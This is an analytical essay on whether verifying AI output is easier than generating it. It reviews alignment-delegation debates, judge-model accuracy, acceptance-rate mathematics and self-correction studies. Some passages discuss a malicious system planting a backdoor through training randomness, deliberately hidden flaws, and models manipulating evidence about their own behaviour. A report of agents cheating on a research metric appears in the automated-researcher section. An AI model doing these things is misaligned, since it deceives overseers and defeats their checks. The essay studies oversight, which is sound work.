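A claim about a single program can cover a huge number of cases. Suppose a contractor delivers a function that takes two 64-bit numbers, and the customer wants to know that no input makes it fail. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible inputs. Trying them all would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests per second, so the customer needs an argument that covers all the inputs at once. How hard it is to find one depends largely on how the contractor wrote the code.

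### With and without a witness

A semiprime is the product of two primes. Making a large one is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm from the product alone that it is a semiprime. Checking is harder than producing here only because the checker lacks the factors. If the producer supplies them, the checker can multiply them and run two quick primality tests.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave a similar example in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A hash function turns a file into a short string, and nobody can practically recover the file from it. Hashing a picture of a dog takes an instant, but someone who sees only the string can't tell whether the picture showed a dog or a teapot. If they also have the picture, they can see that it shows a dog and hash it to check that the strings match.

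One commenter under Wentworth's post argued that a producer who knows an output is right must have either a proof or a reliable process behind it, and that comparing checking with producing is unfair if the checker can't see that proof or process. A customer can therefore insist on getting the reasons along with the output and, as another commenter added, reject any reasons that are too hard to follow.

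This works only if the producer can state its reasons. People sign their names easily, as Leike notes, but it is harder to tell whether a signature is genuine, and few people could explain what makes their own signature theirs. A model might similarly make reliable guesses it can't justify. Leike imagines a model writing code that relies on a certain number being prime, without being able to give any evidence that it is. A second model could point out the missing evidence, and the developers would have to discard the code, even if the number was prime. He also discusses a system that predicts how a drug will affect the body but can't explain why. People would have to run trials to find out whether the drug was safe, and the trials could miss very slow side effects.

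### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

Pointing to a specific flaw in an output can show that the output is wrong. If a reviewer reports that a certain input crashes the contractor's program, the customer can check by running the program on that input. There is usually no similarly short way to show that no input crashes it.

A reader pressed Christiano on this. An AI reports a problem, the developers fix it, and they ask for the next one. But they want to reach a state in which the AI reports that everything is fine and they have reason to believe it. Suppose a program has sixteen flaws that the reviewing model can detect and one that it can't, and each review finds half of the remaining detectable flaws. After four rounds about one detectable flaw is left, and after eight there is probably none. The undetectable flaw remains throughout, and the developers get the same clean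 report they would have got if it weren't there.

The reader also warned that problems that are easy to fix separately can be hard to fix together. A doctor can avoid false alarms by never diagnosing a disease and avoid missed cases by always diagnosing it, but avoiding both is much harder.

Christiano's principle is therefore a good answer to the redundancy objection when the checker must find particular errors, but a weaker one when the checker must certify that none remain, since that can take as much understanding as writing the program did.

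### Producers that hide flaws

Experienced reviewers look for mistakes in the difficult parts of the work, where honest contractors tend to make them, but a dishonest contractor puts the flaw where the reviewer won't look. Leike accepts that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it in the training code.

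Reviewers who suspect sabotage also can't run the code to test it, since running it may be what the saboteur wants. Leike admits that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. Although he argues for delegation, he accepts the redundancy objection's conclusion for this kind of task.

Engineers sometimes avoid this problem by restricting what the producer can send. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code for web pages, because it is hard to verify that the code is harmless. These sites instead accept a simpler notation that leaves much less room for an attack. This applies Christiano's rule in advance, because the site decides what counts as plainly safe before anyone posts.

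### Unwritten wishes

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributed most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to their different views of how easy checking is. He predicted that if he researched any object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. A badly placed screen, for instance, makes his neck sore hours later, and he has to think a bit to connect the pain to the screen.

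Asked about NP, he gave the example of choosing a refrigerator. He can't write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, by his own long-term values, would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a refrigerator was the best wouldn't help him, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to know whether the proof made the right assumptions about them. So a witness is of little help to someone who can't specify what they want.

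One commenter replied that this difficulty comes from Wentworth's lack of a quick formula for scoring refrigerators, not from computation, and that more computing power wouldn't give him one. If he could write down such a formula, he could score every model in the shop and buy the best.

The contractor's code is a mixed case. Software tools can prove that a program meets a written specification. But Wentworth says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that security experts would still be suspicious of the proof's assumptions. The customer may also want things that are hard to specify, such as code that other programmers can easily change.

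Another commenter complained that Wentworth had replaced the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. Unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator count against the first claim only if building a better one would be easier than noticing them. The objection is good because a buyer who can't fully judge a refrigerator is even less able to make one. The example therefore doesn't support the redundancy objection, but it does show that someone can be much better at checking than at doing and still not check well enough to be relied on.

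### Can people judge alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Leike plans to have models do most of this research while people concentrate on evaluating it, which he claims is much easier. He argues that the same is true in many areas of life. Sports audiences can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Employers have to judge their staff in far less time than the work takes. He admits that the market for nutritional supplements is full of poor products because buyers can't test them. Wentworth says much the same about nearly everything in his house.

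Leike's main figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours. Yet the committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 percent of the time on accepting papers rated worthy of a featured presentation.

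The 77 percent is less impressive than it sounds. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, roughly the usual rate at such conferences, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. With 77 percent agreement, each committee would accept some papers that the other rejected, amounting to 11.5 percent of all papers. The reviewers' choices clearly aren't random, but each committee would still reject 46 percent of the papers that the other accepted. Even when the committees agree, both can be wrong, since reviewers can share a blind spot. Leike claims only that evaluating is easier than writing when the task is to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

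He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, research by people would be in trouble too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. A commenter replied to a similar argument that people are more likely to be convinced too easily, by informal arguments that look good but have hidden flaws, and cited the histories of philosophy and cryptography. The commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning how to recognise a good encryption method. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

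The other side answered that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is still easier than inventing it. Both sides can be right. An experienced cryptographer can judge a new cipher with little effort, but the field took decades to build that experience, and alignment research has had less time to do the same.

Wentworth himself objects that people can't outsource what they can't judge. They don't know what to pay attention to, so the work they get back will be bad in ways they don't notice, like the objects in his house. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he added that one hard-to-verify property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it. His examples include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether its concept of "human" extends to new situations the way people's does. A commenter replied that developers can detect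 some kinds of deception and use what they learn to study subtler ones or change the training that produces them. The commenter thought this had a fairly low chance of working for a powerful system, given how little anyone currently understands. Wentworth gives outsourcing a significant probability of success, though he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

Commenting on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Yudkowsky also asked the author how people who can't tell which arguments about alignment are good could justifiably trust an AI to report good ones. The author answered that he would train models to imitate how people improve their views over time, rather than the views they hold now. Because people can't judge the model's research directly, he would test whether it responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. If it did, and if it was not faking its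 good behaviour, he would expect its conclusions after long work to be about as good as people's would have been.

### Judging the researcher

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes evaluating a piece of work by examining it from evaluating it by considering how it was produced. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can ask who wrote and reviewed it. People usually do some of both. A detective might believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

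Researchers often have good evidence that their colleagues are mostly trying to do good research, but less evidence that models are. This limits what anyone can learn about models from the review of human work. The NeurIPS reviewers could finish in 12 hours partly because they assumed that the authors had run the experiments they described.

Developers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to predict how reliable it will be on problems they can't check. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't work if the model is deliberately manipulating the evidence about how it will behave.

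He also argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. Some projects aim to improve a number. Others resemble ordinary science, with experiments that can prove a hypothesis wrong. But some research is conceptual, such as inventing an approach to alignment that nobody can test yet, and the only way to evaluate it is to think and argue about it. People have a poor record of reaching agreement on such questions.

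Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. He is cautiously optimistic, partly because the models only need to match the best human researchers at first. But he points out that developers who rely on a flawed argument that a system is safe may not get a second chance, as they do when a training run fails.

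### Research that a score can judge

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested the easiest part of this plan in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

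Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which the agents had not worked on. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such cases. Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not so neat. It expects evaluation to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck.

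In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten kinds of bad behaviour for which tests already exist, including deception and flattering the user. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found training methods that reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

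Language models grade some of the tests, so Chen and colleagues are only partly right that this work is fairly safe to automate because objective tests, rather than fallible people, measure whether a method works. Passing the safeguards can also mean little. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could only detect large losses. On one test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, which is hard to attribute to chance. Five of the falls were between 9.5 and 12 points, yet every method passed. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but that count includes only the cheating it detected.

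### Research that no score can judge

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* defended delegation by imagining that people have models twice as smart as themselves and need to align models four times as smart. If they failed to align the first models, the commenter argued, more research by people alone is unlikely to change much. If they succeeded, they will do better with the models' help than without it.

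The dilemma leaves out honest models whose mistakes go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect such mistakes to be harder to spot than a person's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. And models can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

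They are especially worried about combining many results into one estimate of whether a new model is safe. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50 percent probability that the model is secretly working against its developers. Ten papers each report a reassuring result, which was certain to appear if the model is honest and had a 50 percent chance of appearing if it is not. If the papers are independent, the probability that the model is dishonest falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that this theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the results would have been reassuring whether or not the model is honest. The probability that the model is dishonest is then about 9 percent.

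A reviewer could check each of the ten papers separately and find no mistakes. The assessor could simplify the sum by asking a model to pick the few papers that matter most, but, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the estimate would then depend on trusting that model's judgement.

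## What a fallible checker adds

A checker that misses some of the generator's errors and rejects some good work can still help, although premise 1 of the redundancy objection, read strictly, requires it to catch every error. A short calculation shows when such a checker helps.

### The accuracy of accepted answers

Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are right. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of right outputs that the checker passes, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Right outputs that pass make up pt of the total, and wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted outputs that are right is therefore

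pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A checker gives the correct verdict 70 percent of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, so t is 70 percent and f is 30 percent. It accepts 490 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers cuts the error rate from 30 percent to 15.5 percent, even though the checker is correct no more often than the generator.

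In exchange, they lose 420 answers, half of which were right. This is a good trade for someone who can leave questions open or pass them to a person, but not for someone who needs all 1,000 answers.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the checker's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. Here the odds rise from 7:3 to 49:9. Accepted answers are therefore more likely to be right than unchecked ones whenever t is larger than f, whether or not the checker could have answered the questions itself.

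If t is smaller than f, the checker lowers accuracy. Suppose it still passes 70 percent of the right answers but now passes every wrong one, because it makes the same mistakes as the generator. It then accepts 490 right answers and 300 wrong ones, so accuracy is 62 percent, compared with 70 percent without a checker.

A good checker can still be inadequate when the generator is rarely right. If only 1 percent of the generator's outputs are right, a checker with t at 90 percent and f at 10 percent will pass 9 of the 10 right outputs in every 1,000, along with 99 wrong ones, so only 8.3 percent of the outputs it accepts are right. For nine in ten of them to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. On very hard tasks, then, the share of accepted outputs that are right depends mostly on how rarely the checker passes a wrong one.

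In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and human raters graded the same GPT-4o answers to legal questions. The raters found 72 percent of the answers right. The model accepted 85 percent of those and only 3.2 percent of the wrong ones, so 98.6 percent of the answers it accepted were right. Its 88.3 percent agreement with the raters understates how well it filtered out wrong answers, because nearly all the disagreements were about right answers that it rejected. However, every question came with an official answer, which a model checking answers to new questions wouldn't have.

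### Trying again until something passes

Someone who needs an answer to every question can ask the generator to try again whenever the checker rejects an attempt. But on any one question, no number of attempts will make up for a weak checker.

Let a be the chance that an attempt passes, which is pt + (1 − p)f. The chance that the first k − 1 attempts all fail to pass is (1 − a)^(k−1). Adding up the chances that a right answer is accepted on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

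pt × (1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …) = pt / a

which is the same formula as before. In the first example, the user needs 1.7 attempts per question on average and ends up with a right answer 84.5 percent of the time. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that something passes, but it doesn't make the thing that passes any more likely to be right.

This limit doesn't apply to proof checkers, because their f is zero. The formula then gives 100 percent even if the generator almost never succeeds, and a low p or t only increases the number of attempts needed.

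Across a set of questions of mixed difficulty, repeated attempts can make the accepted answers worse. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), when many researchers hoped that cheap models could match expensive ones by trying many times. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks that add many more tests to older benchmarks. The original tests served as the checker and the extended tests as ground truth. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off the decimals passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

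Stroebl and colleagues summarised the results for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by dividing the tasks into easy and hard. The model got 87 percent of its attempts right on the easy tasks, which made up 58 percent of the set, and 13 percent right on the hard ones. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. By the formula, an accepted program is correct 96 percent of the time on an easy task but only 37 percent of the time on a hard one. These figures imply the following results for different limits on the number of attempts.

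| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a right program accepted | Tasks with a wrong program accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% |

The model usually solves the easy tasks on the first attempt, so those left after two rejections are nearly all hard. A program that passes on the third attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, it is best not to use the model.

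The measured results were similar. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also found that some weak models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because even their programs that passed were right less often than GPT-4o's first tries.

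Those models are now old, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. But later work has found that f also depends on whose work the checker is reading. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. The checkers passed a larger share of the wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B passed 32 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but 83 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it passed every right solution from Qwen3-32B, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution was right by only 1.2.

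Weak models often make errors that are easy to see. One, asked for the probability that two random primes have an even sum, noted that a certain combination gives an odd sum and then counted it as even. Strong models more often make a mistake early and reason consistently from there.

This is compatible with the 2024 result, in which weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. The checkers were different, but both results could hold even for one checker, because the accuracy of accepted outputs depends on p as well as f. A weak model makes so many more errors that more can get through even if the checker catches a larger share.

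Zhou and colleagues also found that a checker can bring a weak model close to a stronger one. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. The strongest generators gained the least from the same checker.

### Filtering answers and measuring a model

Developers also use models as judges to estimate p, the share of another model's answers that are right. A checker can be much better at estimating p than at choosing good answers, or the reverse.

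The judge in the first example passes 58 percent of the answers, so its raw verdicts would put a model that is right 70 percent of the time at 58 percent. Developers who know t and f can correct for this, since

p = (pass rate − f) / (t − f) = (0.58 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.70

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate method that builds both acceptance rates into the estimate. But the rates may change from one model to the next, which would make the estimate wrong. If the judge passes 40 percent of a new model's wrong answers and the developers assume it still passes 30 percent, they will estimate the model's accuracy at 77.5 percent when it is actually 70 percent.

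Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, showed how far this can distort a ranking. They used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama answers 79 percent of the questions correctly itself, yet the ranking it produced was badly out of order. They also proved that on questions with only two possible answers, a judge can exactly reverse the correct order of a group of models more accurate than itself, if every model in the group is right wherever the judge is right. The best model then has the largest number of correct answers marked wrong, so it gets the lowest score.

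The pattern of the judge's mistakes matters more here than their number. In the researchers' simulation, a judge that was right only 60 percent of the time but made its errors at random ranked the models almost perfectly.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Developers usually correct for the judge's errors by having experts label a few of a model's answers as ground truth and letting the judge grade those and many more. They estimate the judge's average error from the answers that both have graded and subtract it from the judge's average score. The corrected score is right on average. The remaining question is how much more precise it is than an estimate from the experts' labels alone.

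Dorner and colleagues proved that the judge can make each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth on the model's answers. This holds even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. No other method that is correct on average can do better, unless it also models which questions the judge tends to get wrong.

In terms of the acceptance rates, with a again standing for the pass rate,

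ρ² = p(1 − p)(t − f)² / (a(1 − a))

For the first example this is 0.21 × 0.16 / (0.58 × 0.42), or about 0.138, and 1/(1 − 0.138) is 1.16. With this checker, 100 expert labels give an estimate as precise as about 116 would without it. The standard error falls from 4.6 percentage points to 4.3, whereas the same checker nearly halved the error rate when used as a filter.

With the harmful version of that checker, which passes every wrong answer and 70 percent of the right ones, 100 labels are as informative as about 113 would be without a checker. It is almost as useful for measurement as the better checker, because the labels show that a rejection indicates a right answer, and the correction can account for this.

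Their main theorem is about judges that are no more accurate than the model they judge. If such a judge's verdicts are correct at least half of the time, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. This limit applies at every level of accuracy, even when both models are right 99 percent of the time.

If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it checks, at most half of the answers it rejects are really wrong. Suppose that the model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the judge gives at least 10 wrong verdicts. If the judge catches 6 of the errors, it misses 4, so at least 6 of its wrong verdicts must be rejections of right answers. However many errors it catches, it rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so someone still has to check which rejections are correct.

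A judge can come close to the limit. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, and the judge passes 89 percent of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, 100 labels with the judge are as useful as 180 without it. But the benefit is usually smaller. On questions with two possible answers, a judge that is right only where the model is also right can make 100 labels as useful as 112.5 at most.

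Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for real models from the correlations they measured. On MMLU it stayed below a factor of two, and often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot replies in place of experts, and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts increased the saving, but it was still below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

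The theorem assumes that the judge is wrong at least as often as the model, which is plausible when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a judge without the answer key has to answer the question itself. If checking is easier than doing, so that the judge's error rate is only ε times the model's, with ε below 1, the limit rises to 2/ε.

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 2 percent of right answers and 2 percent of wrong ones. Then ε is one fifth and the limit is a factor of ten. The formula gives an actual factor of about 5.2, so 100 labels used with the judge are as useful as about 520 without it.

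The redundancy objection is partly right about measurement. A judge that is no better than the model it grades can replace at most half of the expert labels, though that is still useful when labelling is expensive. Even a much better judge only multiplies the value of the labels, so developers always need some.

Some developers nevertheless rank models by judges' verdicts alone. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when this can be valid. They gave a formal reason to prefer judges that only pass or fail an answer over judges that score it on a longer scale. When they varied the assumptions about judge quality in their experiments, the rankings held up on many datasets but not all.

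### A strong model as generator or as checker

The redundancy objection suggests that if a strong model is available, it should do the work itself. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 181 mathematics problems that most of their models could usually solve. Working alone, GPT-4o got 95.2 percent right, using an average of 482 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) per problem, and the small model Qwen3-4B got 93.8 percent right. When Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions and GPT-4o checked them, 95.4 percent of the accepted solutions were right, and GPT-4o used 193 tokens on each.

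GPT-4o was therefore about equally useful in either role, but doing the work took 2.5 times as many of its tokens as checking. This difference contradicts premise 3 in a case where the checker clearly could have done the work itself.

There is a saving, but the 193-token count overstates it. Qwen3-4B also wrote 551 tokens per problem, which add to the cost even on a small model. The 193 tokens can't include reading those solutions, and companies that sell access to models usually charge for reading too, though at a lower rate. The small model was also nearly as good as GPT-4o to begin with. On harder problems, the checker would have to reject far more attempts, and the small model would have to keep trying.

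The same study has evidence about premise 2, that catching an error requires knowing the correct output. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, this led them to reject correct solutions. In one problem about two bags of coloured balls, a small model correctly answered one third, but GPT-4o calculated one fifth and marked the solution wrong. In the hard group, 39 percent of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution.

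Premise 2 therefore described these models fairly well when they checked a solution by redoing the problem. It doesn't cover cases where a checker can catch an error because the solution contradicts itself, as in the example with the primes. Strong generators contradict themselves less often, so checkers have to rely more on knowing the answer as generators improve.

### Grading questions the judge can't answer

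Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge must be able to answer a question to grade it. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges.

In one of the tasks, the judge saw a right answer and a wrong answer and had to pick the right one. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

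| What GPT-4o saw besides the two answers | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without help, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the others. Seeing its own answer widened this gap, presumably because it marked down answers that differed from its own wrong ones. Another model, Phi-4, judged answers no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

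Seeing an expert's answer raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it couldn't answer itself. It had therefore graded them poorly mainly because it lacked the correct answer, not because they were hard for anyone to grade. With expert answers to compare against, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could be a better judge than GPT-4o without them.

These results support premise 2 for this kind of question. They also show that a single figure for a checker's accuracy can mislead. A judge may have good average values of t and f because many of the questions are easy for it. On the questions where the user most needs help, t and f may be almost equal, in which case the judge's approval is very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

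Mathematical proofs seem to be different. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 judged solutions to olympiad problems fairly well, though it could solve very few of the problems itself. A proof lays out its reasoning, so a reader can find a bad step without knowing how to complete the argument. An answer about accounting rules may depend on a fact that the judge has to know already. The models in the finance study were also older, which may explain some of the difference.

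A judge may not need the full answer if someone gives it the relevant facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge assessed 500 pairs of answers. Its average accuracy on right and wrong answers was 64.5 percent without help, 85.2 percent with the relevant knowledge and 91.9 percent with a reference answer. The last figure is high partly because a right answer repeats the reference, which makes it easy to accept.

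Reference answers can also mislead. When a judge checking summaries was given a reference summary, it flagged more of the correct sentences as wrong, although the increase could have been chance. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when it is one of many. Krumdick and colleagues found that a subtly wrong reference could be worse than none. This is a practical danger, since 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or badly reasoned. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also found that when a reference conflicted with what judges had learned in training, they often relied on their training instead.

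Someone has to produce the correct references, but an expert doesn't have to write them from scratch. When Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges answers that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct, the judges did almost as well as with the experts' answers.

An answer key makes the generator redundant only if the aim is to get answers. Developers who are testing a model already have the answers and want to know whether the model can find them. Each finance question took about an hour to write and verify, but a judge can use the same key to grade every later model.

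## A model that checks itself

When the generator and the checker are the same model, the conclusion of the redundancy objection is trivially true, because the checker already does the generator's job. But that doesn't explain why a model that can find its own mistakes makes them at all, which is the question Huang and colleagues asked. Part of the explanation is that a language model doesn't have one fixed answer to a question. It normally picks each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Each answer is one sample from the model's distribution of possible answers, and many samples reveal more about that distribution than one does.

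### Voting among a model's own answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a simple way to use extra samples from a model. Developers ask the model to reason through the same question step by step many times, then keep the most common final answer. This requires no further training, labelled answers or second model, and it was much more accurate than a single attempt for all four models in the study.

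Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one 70 percent of the time. A majority vote among three independent answers is right if all three are right (34.3 percent) or exactly two are (44.1 percent), for a total of 78.4 percent. With 101 answers, the vote is almost always right. But if the model gives the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the vote is right 35.2 percent of the time with three answers, 31.7 percent with five, and about 2 percent with 101.

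A right answer that the model gives only 40 percent of the time can still win a vote if the wrong answers are scattered. If the other 60 percent is split evenly among six wrong answers, the right one is four times as common as any other, and a vote over many samples will select it. Voting selects the model's most common answer, so it helps only on questions where that answer is right.

Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to what voting will do. A model could be right 70 percent of the time overall because it has a 90 percent chance on two thirds of the questions and a 30 percent chance on the rest, again with one competing wrong answer per question. A majority vote over three answers raises its accuracy only to 72 percent. A vote over a very large number of answers lowers it to 66.7 percent, because the model then gets every hard question wrong.

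*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports how often a model's most common answer was wrong on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A simulation that treated every question as equally hard predicted an error rate of at most 0.6 percent in three of four settings and 8.8 percent in the fourth. The actual rate was 42 to 60 percent. The paper's explanation is that one plausible wrong option can attract nearly all of a model's answers.

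### Asking the model to look again

Developers can also show a model its own answer and ask it to judge the answer (self-verification) or revise it (self-correction). In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) found the same problem in models without special training, which often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Training that rewarded a model for fixing its own errors reversed this, and the model's first attempts improved as well.

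More recent models do better, though the results depend heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that revised their answers with no outside help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. As with Sudoku, a solution is easier to check than to find. Revision removed about two thirds of the models' errors on this task, on average. The paper's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply the following.

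| Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 74% | 0% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| Expert-level questions, multiple choice | 12% | 77% | 11.0% | 13.5% |

On the expert-level questions, the model changed most of its right answers, but its score still rose because it had eight times as many wrong answers to fix. Its starting accuracy was 11 percent, so many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. On the formulas, the model could check whether each answer met the required conditions, so it had no reason to change a right one.

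Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model Stav and colleagues tried on the expert-level questions, improved only from 34.2 to 35.4 percent on them. They suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason. They didn't compare revision with a vote that used the same amount of computation, so their results can't show which is the better use of computation.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, often re-examine their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this in eight such models, using 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each. They identified where the model first reached an answer in each solution and examined the reflection that followed. This reflection made up between 17 and 48 percent of the models' text. More than 90 percent of the reflections confirmed the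 answer the model already had, and the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

Reflection seems to be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better corrections for only 0.3.

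This partly answers Huang and colleagues' question for newer models. Training has moved much of the benefit of checking into the first attempt, so a separate check has less left to find. The study may also understate how much these models correct themselves, because it counts only corrections made after a complete answer. It leaves out mistakes that a model notices and fixes before reaching any answer.

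### The gap on a model's own outputs

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by filtering its answers through its own verdicts. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f) = J(f, filtered) − J(f)

where J(f) is the average score of model f's answers, and J(f, filtered) is the average after the model has discarded the answers it rates badly. By the acceptance formula, a generator that is right 70 percent of the time, with a checker that raises this to 84.5 percent, has a gap of 14.5 points. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the most that the model could have gained. If all questions were equally hard, it would be 14.5/30, or 48 percent, in this example.

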